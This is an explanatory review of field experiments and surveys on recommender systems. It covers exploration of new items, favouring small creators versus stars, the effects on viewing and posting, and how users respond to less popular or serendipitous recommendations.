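*Breaking the Loop* (Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues, 2026) tested six changes to the YouTube Music homepage, each for two weeks with millions of daily visitors. The table shows changes in engagement for four of them, and a dash marks a result that was not statistically significant.

| Change to the recommender | Releases up to 1 day old | Releases up to 7 days old | Music new to the listener | Whole homepage |
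|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed boost for recent releases | – | – | – | −0.28% |
| Correction for position on the page | – | −3.39% | +4.70% | – |
| Boost for items with uncertain scores | +7.75% | +3.30% | – | – |
| More weight on uncertain items in training | +4.33% | – | −1.46% | −0.40% |

The fixed boost worked for only a few days before a feedback loop largely undid it. The system showed new releases much more often at first, but many listeners didn't click on them. Other parts of the system then demoted these songs, and the retrained model learned that they got few reactions for their exposure.

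The position correction adjusts the model's estimates for the advantage of a high place on the page. It increased showings for the least-shown fifth of items by 9.2% and helped listeners find unfamiliar music, but engagement with new releases fell. Ranganathan and colleagues explain that new releases by popular artists had benefited from the position bias. A platform can therefore spread attention towards less popular music while reducing engagement with new songs.

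The boost for uncertain items did best on new releases, though it also reduced the variety of artists. But engagement with the newest releases still rose by 5.32% when Ranganathan and colleagues added the uncertainty estimate to the model without using it for ranking, a result they can't fully explain. The boost itself may therefore account for only a small part of the 7.75% gain, and two weeks is too short to see whether listeners benefited in the long run.

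### Better audiences for trials

A platform can also learn more from each trial by choosing its audience carefully. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem*, tested a filter for exploratory recommendations on a large short-video service. The filter skips a showing if

predicted chance that this user is satisfied < μ − 2σ

where μ is the estimated satisfaction rate for the item among everyone who has seen it and σ is the uncertainty of that estimate. Suppose a video has satisfied 20 of its first 200 viewers, and the service starts from the assumption that new videos satisfy about 3%, with a prior of Beta(3, 97). Its estimated rate is then 7.7%, with an uncertainty of 1.5 percentage points, so the filter skips users whose predicted chance is below 4.6%. A video that nobody has seen has such an uncertain estimate that the filter excludes nobody.

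In a live test that split both the users and the catalogue, the filter cut exploratory showings by 20%, yet the number of videos the service could recommend grew by 10%. Users were also more satisfied with the exploratory videos they saw. A service can sometimes explore more without adding trial showings, because showing a video to the wrong people uses up its trial and reveals little about its appeal.

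The choice of early signals matters too. A podcast may be valuable because people keep listening for months, but a platform cannot wait that long before deciding whether to recommend it. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a recommender that updates its estimates from early listening instead of waiting for the full 60-day outcome. In a live test, it shifted recommendations of recent podcasts towards those that later kept their listeners.

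### Bedtime reminders that increased late-night use

Exploration can also reveal a user's taste for something already popular. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analysed a campaign to reduce late-night use of one of China's largest short-video platforms. In spring 2022, 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For about a week, the platform raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of users.

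Each user's boost ended as soon as one reminder had appeared in their feed. The average feed contained about 400 videos a day. About 18% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group.

Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from each group. During the campaign, the treatment group spent 14.75% more time on the app late at night and 2.18% more time overall. Total use remained about 0.8% to 1.0% higher for the next six weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher after eight weeks.

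They attribute the increase to forced exploration. The platform had rarely shown celebrity videos to some users, so it had little evidence that these users would like them. The reminders produced new reactions, which changed what the recommender showed. Over the following eight weeks, the treatment group's feeds contained larger shares of games, anime, sports and celebrity videos, and smaller shares of videos about cars and books. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign tended to gain the most.

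The reminders could also have worked as advertisements. Seeing a favourite actor might make people want more celebrity videos even if the recommender learned nothing. Luo and colleagues argue that people would then have become especially likely to watch recommended celebrity-related videos. Instead, they became more likely to watch recommendations from almost every category. Time spent on live streams, which this recommender did not control, stayed the same, so it is also less likely that people became more attached to the whole app.

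Random assignment makes the increase in use convincing, but the explanation is less certain because Luo and colleagues could not see how the recommender's estimates of users' tastes changed. After the campaign, the share of celebrity videos in recommendations rose by only 0.6%, while the share of games rose by 3.9%, which is odd if the system had mainly discovered a taste for celebrities. People who stay up late may watch more games, so the change in their feeds could partly be a result of late-night use rather than its cause. The theory predicts the strongest response among users who had seen a moderate number of celebrity videos before the campaign. The estimates follow this pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant.

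The two groups also shared training data, so some of what the system learned from treated users may have changed the control group's recommendations. If so, the true effect is larger than the measured one.

None of this required helping small creators, since the celebrities had between 100,000 and more than 10 million followers, with a median of 1.12 million. The platform had plenty of evidence that they were popular but may have had little evidence about whether a particular viewer would like them. This kind of exploration tests items when little is known about how a particular user will respond to them, so it can include famous ones.

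### More use and more welfare

The campaign increased engagement, the platform's main business measure, but failed at its stated aim of getting people to sleep. Users may have enjoyed the extra videos, and there is some value in matching videos to their tastes more closely. But watching videos they enjoy at 2 a.m. can make the next day worse, and the study measured time on the app, not sleep or regret.

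Su and colleagues' outcome is a closer measure of welfare because it excludes users whom the model predicts to be dissatisfied. But it still depends on predicted survey answers about what people watched, and a viewer may be satisfied with every video yet wish afterwards that they had spent the evening differently.

Longer experiments can reveal some cases where engagement and welfare diverge. Participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe thought that effects seldom change direction over time, but named changes to content quality as an exception. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in the comparison group after three months. When Facebook weakened its ranking rules against low-quality content for some users, those users were more active after one month but less active after two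 years.

In both cases, poor content raised engagement for a while and then made people use the service less. A longer test of the bedtime reminders might not have exposed a problem, because people can lose sleep for months and keep coming back. Late-night use was still higher eight weeks after the campaign, and a platform judging the change by engagement would have counted this as a lasting success.

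## Field experiments on favouring small creators

The bedtime campaign gave extra exposure to creators who were already famous. Other platforms have tested the opposite, by giving small creators a larger audience or by showing some users fewer famous creators. They have also tested showing viewers fewer small creators. The results differ for watching and posting, so whether a change looks like a success can depend on which of the two a platform measures.

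### Viewers who saw fewer small creators

*Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development*, by Hu, Huang and Zhang, reports two experiments on an Asian short-video platform with more than 300 million daily users. It defines small creators as those with fewer than 1,000 followers, about 99% of all creators on the platform.

The viewers' experiment ran from 2 to 12 December 2022 and covered 13.6 million people. The platform randomly chose a third of them and removed half of small creators' videos from their pool of candidates before the recommender ran. The recommender stayed the same, and the other viewers kept the full pool.

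People with the reduced pool watched 0.33% longer, which is about 19 seconds for someone who watches 95 minutes a day. The uncertainty range is roughly 0.04% to 0.61%, so the true effect could be close to zero.

Removing videos could not raise watch time if the recommender predicted it perfectly and aimed at nothing else. This recommender was probably showing small creators more often than watch time alone would justify. It may have overestimated the watch time of videos on which it had little data, given weight to other reactions such as likes, or already reserved some places for newcomers. The test provides no evidence that the platform was losing viewing time by neglecting small creators.

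Hiding random videos from all kinds of creators had lowered viewing time on Snapchat, so small creators' videos were evidently easier to replace. But like other tests that split only the users into groups, this one leaves out the value of any future hits among small creators' videos.

### Active and less active viewers

The average combines opposite responses from two groups of viewers. Hu and colleagues counted viewers as active if they had watched more than a set number of videos in the week before the experiment. This small group accounted for 42% of all watch time. The published estimates imply that active viewers watched about 0.1% less with the reduced pool, while less active viewers watched about 0.4% longer.

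The difference between the groups is statistically significant, but the fall among active viewers alone is not, judging by the reported standard errors. The evidence that active viewers gain less than the other group from losing small creators is therefore stronger than the evidence that the loss harms them.

Hu and colleagues attribute the average gain to quality. In a separate sample of 188 million creators, viewers watched at least 90% of a video in 15.7% of views for small creators and 36.0% for other creators. But a recommender has less information about who would like a small creator's videos, so some of this gap could come from showing them to the wrong people.

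They attribute the response of active viewers to a liking for variety. Small creators each spread their videos over more topics than other creators did, and the removal reduced the number of categories that active viewers watched, though only by about 0.2%. The topic measure also describes the variety within each creator's output, not the variety small creators add together.

In CUHK Business School's *Small video content creators may be mightier than they look*, Zhang advises platforms to keep active viewers engaged by promoting small creators, and to show less active viewers popular content from stars. Nobody had tested this combined strategy when Hu and colleagues proposed it. The expected gain in active viewers' watch time is small and uncertain, and showing less active viewers more content from stars would take exposure away from small creators.

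### Creators who got a larger audience

The experiment on creators ran earlier the same year, from 18 March to 1 April, and covered 960,401 small creators. The platform raised the ranking weight of videos by a randomly chosen half of them, who got 265.65% more exposure than the other half, or about 3.7 times as much.

The boosted creators uploaded 5.87% more videos, with a margin of error from about 3.5% to 8.3%. This is a modest response to such a large boost. Among creators who posted at least one video, the boosted ones posted on 2.89% more days. The length of their videos did not change, but they commented more on their own videos and wrote 36.65% more replies per video to other people's comments. This may mean they were more motivated, though a larger audience also leaves more comments to answer.

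Boosted creators gained 289.81% more new followers than the control group, or 3.9 times as many. Exposure had risen almost as much, so the number of new followers per showing rose only about 7%. Most of the growth came from the platform's extra showings. The average also depends on a few big successes. One creator's gain equalled about 7% of all the new followers in the experiment.

Hu and colleagues found no sign that the extra videos were worse. The share of viewers who liked or commented did not change significantly, and the share who forwarded a video rose slightly. But these rates cover only views that lasted beyond a minimum time, about 78% of the total, so they would not show whether the boost had put videos in front of many people who swiped away at once. They also cover only the 19% of creators who uploaded something during the experiment, and the boost itself may have changed which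 creators uploaded.

### Small creators who were already popular

Some small creators have large audiences despite having few followers. About 1% of the creators in the experiment had passed a viewing threshold in the two weeks before it began. This group received 79% of all views and made 18% of uploads.

With the boost, these popular small creators each posted, on average, about seven times as many extra videos as other small creators and gained about 80 times as many extra followers. They made up about 1% of the sample but received roughly 40% to 50% of all the extra followers. In percentage terms, their uploads rose less, by about 3% compared with 6% for the others, because they already posted far more.

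Hu and colleagues conclude that popular small creators make better use of exposure and that platforms should favour them. But a higher ranking weight probably gave the most extra showings to videos that already ranked fairly well, so popular small creators may simply have received more exposure.

A platform can have good commercial reasons to support this group, but it can't justify that support as a way to learn about unknown creators, because the recommender had already collected plenty of reactions to the group's videos. A cut-off of 1,000 followers puts them in the same category as people whose videos almost nobody has seen, so it is a poor guide to which creators the platform lacks information about.

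### Viewers who saw fewer stars

Another experiment changed what people watched and measured how much they posted themselves. Zeng, Zhang and two colleagues worked with a large video platform, which they call Platform V, and reported the results in *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*.

From 8 to 15 January 2021, Platform V stopped recommending some highly popular creators to a random 10% of its users and used another 10% as the control group. The platform counted about 0.3% of its creators as highly popular and withheld a random 15% of those, or fewer than one creator in 2,000. This lowered the typical follower count of the creators that users in the first group watched by about a quarter.

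Zeng and colleagues analysed 100,000 users from the two groups, all of whom had both watched and uploaded at least one video in the previous 30 days. Such users make about 90% of the platform's videos but account for only 30% of its viewing. The results therefore describe people who already post, not the much larger group who only watch.

Users who saw fewer stars watched 1.34% less and uploaded 2.71% more videos. Both effects are statistically significant, with confidence intervals of about 0.9% to 1.8% for the drop in viewing and 1.4% to 4.0% for the rise in uploads. Likes, comments and shares per uploaded video did not change significantly over the long run. This is only a rough check on quality, because showing users fewer stars may have affected who chose to post.

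These users posted more because of what they saw. Unlike the boosted creators in the other experiment, they got no extra exposure for their own videos, and the change had no detectable effect on their follower counts.

### Why smaller creators might prompt people to post

Zeng and colleagues suggest two explanations. People who find their feed less absorbing may stop watching sooner and have more time to make videos. They may also compare themselves with the creators they see, and seeing ordinary people recommended instead of stars may make them feel that they have a chance of competing.

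The time users saved by watching less could alone account for the increase in posting. The sampled users posted on about 15% of days. If they posted one video on each of those days, a 2.71% increase would be about one and a half extra videos a year. A user who normally watches for an hour a day would save almost five hours a year by watching 1.34% less. In the researchers' model, a single video takes a little over an hour, so the time saved would be more than enough to make the extra videos.

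The experiment cannot separate the two explanations. If people post more because a less absorbing feed leaves them spare time, any duller feed would have the same effect, whatever the size of its creators. If they post more because they compare themselves with the creators they see, the creators' size is what encourages them. A platform could test this by showing some users videos that suit them slightly less well but come from creators as famous as those they usually see. If those users also post more, spare time must be at least part of the reason.

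### What the structural model recommends

To work out how popular the recommended creators should be, Zeng and colleagues built a model of how users divide their free time. Each user chooses the time *x* spent watching, the number *y* of videos to upload and the time *o* left for other leisure, so as to get the most from

ψₓ ln(x + 1) + ψᵧ y + o

The time for all three has to fit into a fixed amount of leisure K:

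x + c₁y + c₂y² + o = K

The logarithm means that each extra minute of watching is worth less than the one before. The values of watching and posting both depend on how popular the recommended creators are:

ψₓ = a₀ + a₁ log(Q) + chance

ψᵧ = b₁ (Q ÷ q) + chance

Here Q is the typical follower count of the recommended creators and q is the user's own. The estimates of a₁ are positive, so people enjoy watching more when creators are more popular. Those of b₁ are negative, so posting becomes less attractive when the recommended creators are far more popular than the user. Because the formula uses a ratio, the same feed discourages someone with 100 followers ten times as much as someone with 1,000. The model assumes that comparison affects posting, although the experiment could not isolate this effect.

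In the model, the platform maximises total watch time plus a fixed value for each upload. If it gives uploads no value, it should recommend the most popular creators allowed, at the 99th percentile of the videos on offer, which is close to what Platform V was already doing. With the platform's own value for an upload, the best single popularity level for everyone is the 94th percentile, which raises total value by 5%.

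Choosing a separate level for each of four types of user raises it by 7%. The model's recommended level is the 71st percentile for the one-third of users whose posting reacts most strongly, and the 98th or 99th for everyone else, so most people's feeds would hardly change. A creator at the 94th percentile is still much more popular than most creators.

Platform V does not disclose how much it values an upload, but the experiment gives an idea of how high that value would have to be to justify showing fewer stars. If the platform made this change only for people who also post, it would lose 1.34% of the 30% of viewing they account for, or 0.4% of all viewing. It would gain 2.71% on 90% of uploads, or 2.4% of all uploads. The change would be worthwhile if the total value of uploads to the platform were more than about a sixth of the total value of viewing. If it made the change for everyone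 and other viewers reacted in the same way, that threshold would be more than half.

The recommendation of the 71st percentile is less reliable than the general case for recommending less popular creators. The experiment lowered the typical popularity of recommended creators by a quarter, and moving from the 99th percentile to the 71st would probably be a far larger change. The model also overstated both effects when Zeng and colleagues used it to reproduce the experiment, predicting a fall of about 1.9% in viewing and a rise of 3.5% in uploads.

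### X's boost for mutual followers

On 13 July 2026, X announced a ranking change that could also help small accounts. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, described it as a small tweak to show people's posts more often to their "mutuals", meaning followers whom they follow back. *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes Bier as explaining that the algorithm had been missing information about mutuals, so friends appeared less often in people's replies, which felt "more like a battleground with people you don't recognize". *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (Moon, 2026) also describes the change as a boost for replies among friends.

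X's July change, as announced, boosted mutual followers. A 1.8% rise in original posts and a 0.13% fall in total time on the app have been attributed to the change. Neither figure appears in Bier's announcement, so it is uncertain how X measured them and whether they describe this boost or another test.

Showing users' posts more often to their mutuals (followers they follow back) favours small accounts, even though the boost doesn't depend on account size. Suppose 60 of an ordinary user's 100 followers are mutuals, and the boost shows them the user's posts 50% more often. If all followers saw the posts equally often before, the user's total views from followers rise by 30%. A star with a million followers and 500 mutuals gains only 0.025%. Ordinary users may then post more because more of their friends see and answer their posts.

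A boost for mutuals helps small accounts reach people who already know them, but it can leave less room for strangers. X's published code from 2025 already lowered the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow, and the boost adds to that disadvantage. Bier expected the change to help "clusters form around interests", but a newcomer with no mutuals gains nothing from it directly.

Complaints of repetitive timelines fit this mechanism, though they are only anecdotal. If a user has 30 mutuals who each post twice a day, those 30 people could fill 60 places in the feed.

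X may have a separate way of introducing small accounts to strangers. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the public code from December 2026, the user Mick reports that X can show strangers a brand-new original post at around the 16th place in their feed if its author has fewer than 50,000 followers. X had just limited this to people who read the post's language. Mick also reports that the code gives a predicted reply between accounts that follow each other 20 points, about 28 times as many as a like, so those accounts still had an advantage.

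The language rule should make these trials more informative, but the code doesn't show how many posts get a trial or how many succeed.

### Costs and gains compared

The table shows what each test changed and what happened to viewing and posting. In the viewers' experiment, viewing rose when small creators' videos were removed, which is evidence against showing more of them.

| Test | Change | People compared | Viewing | Posting |
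|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, viewers | Half of small creators' videos removed | 13.6 million viewers | +0.33% | Effect not reported |
| Hu and colleagues, creators | 265.65% more exposure for small creators | 960,401 small creators | Effect not reported | +5.87% |
| Zeng and colleagues | Some stars withheld | 100,000 users who watch and post | −1.34% | +2.71% |
| X, July 2026 | Posts shown more to mutual followers | Unknown | −0.13% (unconfirmed) | +1.8% (unconfirmed) |

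Only the experiment at Platform V reliably measured both outcomes for the same people. The two experiments by Hu and colleagues cannot be combined into a single estimate of the trade-off, because one removed videos and the other raised their ranking. Nobody measured how much boosting creators reduced viewing time.

If X's figures are right, its change raised posting by about 14% for every 1% of time lost, compared with 2% at Platform V. This is plausible, since people lose little by seeing a friend's post instead of a stranger's, and friends are more likely to reply. It would suggest that the way to get ordinary people to post with the least loss of time is to show their work to their friends, but this doesn't help viewers who would have enjoyed an unknown creator.

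### Whether watch time measures value

Most of the evidence against favouring small creators is a small loss of watch time, which is as imperfect a measure of the benefit to users here as it was for the bedtime reminders. A user who watches 1.34% less might spend the time on something better. Zeng and colleagues' model includes some value to users from other leisure but leaves it out of the platform's objective, so the recommended policy is the best one for the platform, not necessarily for its users.

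Watch time also gives more weight to heavy users. On the platform Hu and colleagues studied, a small minority of users accounted for 42% of watch time. An extra minute may be worth less for someone who watches all evening than for someone who opens the app once a week.

The loss in viewing should still carry some weight. Viewers were less likely to finish small creators' videos, and less active viewers watched more when they were shown fewer of those videos. Neither experiment asked people whether they were satisfied or had discovered anything they valued, so there is no reason to assume that an unmeasured benefit outweighed the measured loss.

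### Whether extra uploads are worth having

A platform that already has far more videos than anyone could watch gains little from adding similar ones. The formula that Shen and colleagues fitted to viewing on Snapchat gives a rough estimate of the gain. Increasing the catalogue by 2.4%, as in the calculation for Platform V, would raise viewing time by about 0.16% if the new videos were as good as the existing ones. The platform would lose 0.4% by showing fewer stars to people who post, so the exchange looks like a net loss in viewing time, though the formula comes from another service and may not apply closely.

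Extra uploads can have other benefits. Zeng and colleagues point out that posting can help people make friends and feel part of a community, which may keep them on the platform. A video can be worth making even if only 20 friends watch it. New creators may also improve with practice, although neither experiment lasted long enough to show it.

Uploads are probably a weaker measure of effort now than in 2021 and 2022, when these experiments took place. Shi and colleagues found that creators who started using an AI video tool uploaded more videos but got about the same total views. A boost that led creators to generate more AI videos like these would raise the upload count without giving viewers much.

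### Boosting every small creator at once

The creators' experiment gave extra exposure to some small creators but not others. A platform has a limited number of showings, so it may not be able to do the same for all of them. If small creators get 10% of all showings, multiplying their exposure by 3.7 would give them 37% and reduce everyone else's share from 90% to 63%. If they started with more than about 27%, the same boost would need more showings than the platform has.

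The boosted creators also competed with the control group, so some of their gains may have come at the expense of creators who got no boost. Hu and colleagues expected this effect to be minor because the experiment used less than 1% of the platform's traffic. In a full launch, small creators would compete with each other on equal terms again. If they also uploaded 5.87% more videos, each video would get about 5.5% fewer showings than if uploads had stayed the same.

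How much of the extra posting would last depends on why creators post more. Someone who posts more because 300 people watched instead of 80 may still do so if everyone else also gets 300 viewers, but someone motivated by catching up with rivals would lose that motivation. The excitement of a sudden audience may also fade after two weeks, while new followers could keep a creator posting for longer.

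Platform V withheld its chosen stars from only 10% of users, so the stars kept most of their audience and had little reason to change their behaviour. If the platform withheld them from all users, some might leave. Hu and colleagues cite research on streaming services in which a star's departure led other creators to produce less, by 17% to 20% in one case. Small creators may therefore benefit from the audience that stars attract, even while competing with them for places in the feed.

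A platform could test these effects by boosting all small creators in some countries and none in others. Creators who share an audience would then be in the same group, and the platform could compare total viewing, total posting and the number of creators who stay over a year or more.

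## How users respond to less popular recommendations

Serendipity depends on what users expected and valued, so the most direct way to detect it is to ask them. Watch time and upload counts do not show whether a viewer found anything worthwhile. Surveys of shoppers, film viewers and music listeners give some support to recommending less popular items, but the results depend heavily on the questions used.

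### Asking people about serendipity

Surveys usually split serendipity into surprise, relevance and discovery. People rate statements such as "The item recommended to me is unexpected" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). *The Serendiptionnaire* (Binst and Smets, 2026) compared the questions from seven earlier studies and found that they measured quite different experiences. Researchers most often borrow the novelty questions from ResQue, a general questionnaire about recommenders. Its designers thought people would confuse serendipity with novelty, so they advised asking only about novelty. When these questions are used to measure serendipity, someone shown a dull film they had never heard of would score high.

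Binst and Smets wrote new questions and tested the wording in 27 interviews with people who had just browsed services such as TikTok and Spotify. Small changes in wording mattered. One woman took "outside my typical preferences" to mean things she would rather not see. A man agreed that he had found a hidden gem on Instagram, but said he could easily have found it on YouTube. The final questionnaire therefore has separate scales for qualities such as whether an item was hard to find, new, unusual or interesting. The interviews show that people understand the questions, but they don't show whether high scores predict what people do later.

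### Estimating serendipity without asking

Surveys are slow and expensive, so researchers often calculate an offline score from a log of past behaviour. Two common scores measure an item's rarity and its distance from what the user has clicked before:

rarity = −log₂(share of all users who have clicked the item)

distance = average of 1 − (categories the two items share ÷ all categories of either item)

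Kotkov, Veijalainen and Wang (2017) explain in *A Serendipity-Oriented Greedy Algorithm for Recommendations* that rarity scores are used because people tend to know popular items already, so items that are new to them are usually unpopular. But an unpopular item that is new to a user may still be of no use to them.

Suppose a shopper who lives in a city flat has only ever looked at cameras. A shop with a million users could recommend a hoof trimmer for sheep, which ten users have clicked, or a bestselling guide to birdwatching, which 100,000 have clicked. The hoof trimmer would be useless to this shopper, while the guide would give them a new hobby. Neither item shares a category with cameras, so both get the maximum distance of 1. The hoof trimmer's rarity is 16.6 and the guide's is 3.3, so the rarity score strongly favours the hoof trimmer.

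Many researchers multiply surprise by relevance to prevent this, but that doesn't always work. If the shopper rates the trimmer's relevance 1 out of 5 and the guide's 4, the trimmer still scores higher, 16.6 to 13.3. A relevance scale that starts at zero would solve the problem here. In a purely offline test, however, the recommender has to estimate relevance itself, and its estimates are least reliable for items with few clicks.

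Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *User Validation of Recommendation Serendipity Metrics*, compared such scores with the answers of 11,429 users of the Chinese shopping app Taobao. Each user rated one recommended product. The table shows how closely some of the scores followed the ratings, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Score | Correlation with "unexpected" | Correlation with "a pleasant surprise" |
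|---|---|---|
| Rarity | 0.05 | −0.04 |
| Distance | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| Distance × the user's relevance rating | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Distance × relevance × timeliness ratings | 0.17 | 0.72 |

Rarity was almost useless for predicting whether people felt surprised, let alone pleasantly surprised. The combined scores appear to predict much better, but they include relevance and timeliness ratings from the same questionnaire as the answers they predict. Nearly all of the improvement must come from those ratings, since distance alone had no useful relation to pleasant surprise.

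### Shoppers on Taobao

In *How Serendipity Improves User Satisfaction with Recommendations?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2019) examined what correlated with satisfaction among 2,348 people. Their data came from the first three weeks of the same survey, in December 2017 and January 2018, so the two papers are not independent.

Shoppers who rated a recommendation about 1.5 points higher for pleasant surprise tended to rate their satisfaction about a third of a point higher, with the other ratings held equal. Timeliness and relevance were linked to satisfaction nearly as strongly as pleasant surprise was, while novelty's direct link was about a quarter as strong. Timeliness also predicted pleasant surprise better than relevance, unexpectedness or novelty did, but recommending less popular products does not in itself make recommendations more timely.

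These links do not prove that serendipity causes satisfaction. People gave all the ratings within minutes, and someone who likes a product will probably call it both a pleasant surprise and a satisfying recommendation. The comparison between recommenders is stronger evidence because Chen and colleagues assigned the recommenders at random. In the table, a higher average rank means higher ratings, and all four average ranks would be near 1,175 if users rated the recommenders equally well.

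| Recommender | Unexpected | Pleasant surprise | Satisfaction | Users who clicked the product again that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most-clicked product | 1,301 | 1,062 | 1,013 | 0% |
| Aimed at relevance | 1,178 | 1,143 | 1,155 | 1.0% |
| Aimed at novelty | 1,102 | 1,183 | 1,184 | 6.1% |
| Aimed at serendipity | 1,122 | 1,306 | 1,340 | over 17% |

The most popular product surprised people most and pleased them least, probably because it had nothing to do with their interests. Rarity scores are based on the opposite assumption. The serendipity recommender did best on satisfaction. It selected products in other categories that people with related browsing histories had clicked, giving extra weight to the order of those clicks, and did not select products for being unpopular. Its success is therefore stronger evidence for better matching across categories than for giving unpopular products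 a bonus.

### Film viewers on MovieLens

A survey of film viewers found no such gain in satisfaction. In *Investigating Serendipity in Recommender Systems Based on Real User Feedback*, Kotkov, Konstan and colleagues (2018) tested eight definitions of serendipity on MovieLens, a film recommendation site. Each definition combined users' answers to several statements, such as whether they had first heard of a film through the site, had expected to enjoy it or usually watched films of that type. According to Chen and colleagues, 475 users took part, and films that met most of the definitions broadened people's preferences, but serendipity had no effect on satisfaction under any definition. The published data cover 2,150 answers about 1,678 films.

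The MovieLens and Taobao results may differ because the surveys asked different questions. Calling a product "a pleasant surprise" implies that it is good, whereas a film can be new, unusual and hard to find without being enjoyable. The Taobao shoppers also judged a product from a picture and a short description, while the MovieLens users answered questions about films they had watched. Both surveys are several years old and provide little evidence about short-video feeds.

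Users' satisfaction with a service can also differ from their satisfaction with each item. Zhang and three co-authors tested a music recommender called Auralist on 21 people in 2012. As Chen and colleagues describe it, most participants preferred the version designed for serendipity but gave its individual recommendations lower ratings. The study is too small to be more than weak evidence, but a platform that removed every item with a below-average rating might also remove what people liked about the service.

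### Less popular songs

In *Putting Popularity Bias Mitigation to the Test*, Ungruh, Dinnissen and colleagues (2024) directly varied how popular the recommended songs were. Between August 2023 and January 2024, 40 Spotify users each received three lists of 25 songs in random order. They listened to previews, picked five songs from each list that they might add to a playlist, and answered questions about the list.

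One list came from an ordinary recommender. It contained none of the least popular songs, which Ungruh and colleagues define as those that together account for the bottom 20% of listening in their data. These made up about 76% of the catalogue and 36% of the participants' own listening profiles. The other two lists reordered the recommender's top 5,000 candidates:

- Calibrated Popularity matched the mix of popular and unpopular songs in each person's profile. The least popular songs made up 28% of these lists.
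- FA*IR guaranteed places for the least popular songs, whatever the person's profile looked like. They made up 81% of these lists.

Neither FA*IR nor Calibrated Popularity had a detectable effect on satisfaction with the list, satisfaction with the chosen songs or the perceived usefulness of the recommender. The choice of list explained only about 0.5% of the variation in each measure. People noticed that the FA*IR songs were less popular and less familiar. They noticed no change with Calibrated Popularity, which isn't surprising because its lists shared roughly 16 of their 25 songs with the ordinary ones.

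Ungruh and colleagues used a statistical model of the answers to explain why less familiar songs did not lower satisfaction. Familiarity made people think better of the recommendations, but unfamiliar songs gave them a stronger sense of discovering music and broadening their taste, which was the best predictor of satisfaction. Suppose, for example, that making a list one point less familiar lowers satisfaction by 0.3 points directly but raises the sense of discovery enough to add 0.3 points. Average satisfaction then stays the same. If the unfamiliar songs do not feel like discoveries, satisfaction falls by 0.3 points.

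The unchanged satisfaction is weaker evidence than it seems. Ungruh and colleagues' statistical test treated the 120 sets of answers as if each came from a different person. With 40 ratings per list, such a test has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 standard deviations between two lists, so it could easily miss a smaller drop in satisfaction. They also asked people to look for songs to add to a playlist, a task that rewards discovery. Someone who wants background music while cooking may care more about familiarity.

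The recommender had placed the unpopular songs among its best 5,000 candidates for each listener, out of more than 2.2 million songs, so they were not a random sample of obscure music. The study suggests that listeners accept obscure songs that suit them, but it provides little evidence about songs the system cannot yet match to anyone.

Klimashevskaia and colleagues tested Calibrated Popularity on a working film service in 2023. Ungruh and colleagues report that users interacted with the calibrated lists about as often as with ordinary ones, even though the calibrated lists contained more of the least popular films. This is useful evidence because nobody had asked these users to explore. However, clicks measure interest, so similar click rates do not show that users enjoyed the films equally or found them surprising.

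### Users who prefer popular items

Recommending less popular items to everyone may suit some users and annoy others. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, published in April 2026 by Schirmer and colleagues, most of them at Amazon Music, argues that a recommender should match each user's taste for popular items.

Their measure compares the popularity of a user's recommendations with that of the user's history. Suppose half of the films recommended to someone have fewer than 500 ratings. If half of the films in that person's history also have fewer than 500, the two match at the midpoint. If 80% do, the recommendations are too popular. The full measure repeats the comparison at several points:

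mismatch = average of (τ − τ̂)²

Here τ is the share of recommended items below a certain popularity and τ̂ is the share of the user's past items below it. In the example, the midpoint contributes (0.5 − 0.8)² = 0.09. Comparing several points matters for people with mixed tastes. A list of moderately popular films would poorly suit someone who watches both blockbusters and very obscure films, even if its average popularity matched that of their past films.

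To reduce the mismatch, Schirmer and colleagues adjust the numbers a neural network uses internally to represent a user.

1. They feed the network random sequences of very popular items and of unpopular items. The average difference between the network's internal numbers gives a direction *v* that points from popular to unpopular.
2. A simple model estimates *e*, the amount by which a user's recommendations are too popular. It is negative if they are not popular enough.
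3. The system changes the user's internal numbers *x* to x + λ × e × v, where λ sets the overall strength.

The method therefore moves some users towards popular items and others away from them, without retraining the network. Schirmer and colleagues compared it with a uniform version that pushes everyone towards unpopular items by the same amount. The table shows the change in mismatch at the strongest setting that lowered prediction accuracy by no more than 10%.

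| Dataset | Users | Personal adjustment | Uniform push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foursquare (visits to places in Tokyo) | 2,293 | −4% | +143% |
| MovieLens, smaller set | 6,040 | −16% | +106% |
| MovieLens, larger set | 138,493 | −9% | −10% |
| RateBeer (beer reviews) | 12,221 | −9% | Increase |

The uniform push more than doubled the mismatch in two of the four datasets. A gentler push would have done less damage, and on the larger MovieLens set the uniform push worked as well as the personal adjustment. But in both MovieLens sets and in RateBeer, the ordinary recommender already suggested items slightly less popular, on average, than those people had chosen before, so a platform that pushed less popular items because it assumed its recommender favoured hits too much would have made the match worse for the typical user.

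The method can reproduce the popularity of users' past choices, but no user saw these recommendations, so the results don't show whether people want this. Ungruh and colleagues tested calibrated lists that matched participants' profiles almost perfectly and found no gain in satisfaction. Their sample was small and the calibrated lists resembled the ordinary ones, so matching may still help some people, though this is unproven.

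### Whether past choices reveal taste

A user's history also reflects what the system has shown them. Suppose a service has played a listener 95 hits and 5 obscure songs, and the listener liked one in five of each. The listener's history of likes then contains 19 hits and one obscure song. A system that matches this history will keep playing 95% hits, although the listener likes both kinds equally often.

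A second listener might like one in five hits but only one in 50 obscure songs. After five obscure songs, this listener has probably liked none, but there is a 33% chance that the first listener has liked none either. The service has to play more obscure songs to tell the two apart reliably. After 50, the first listener will have liked about ten and the second about one. The second listener would have liked about nine more songs if the service had played 50 hits instead, but after the trial it can go back to playing them hits.

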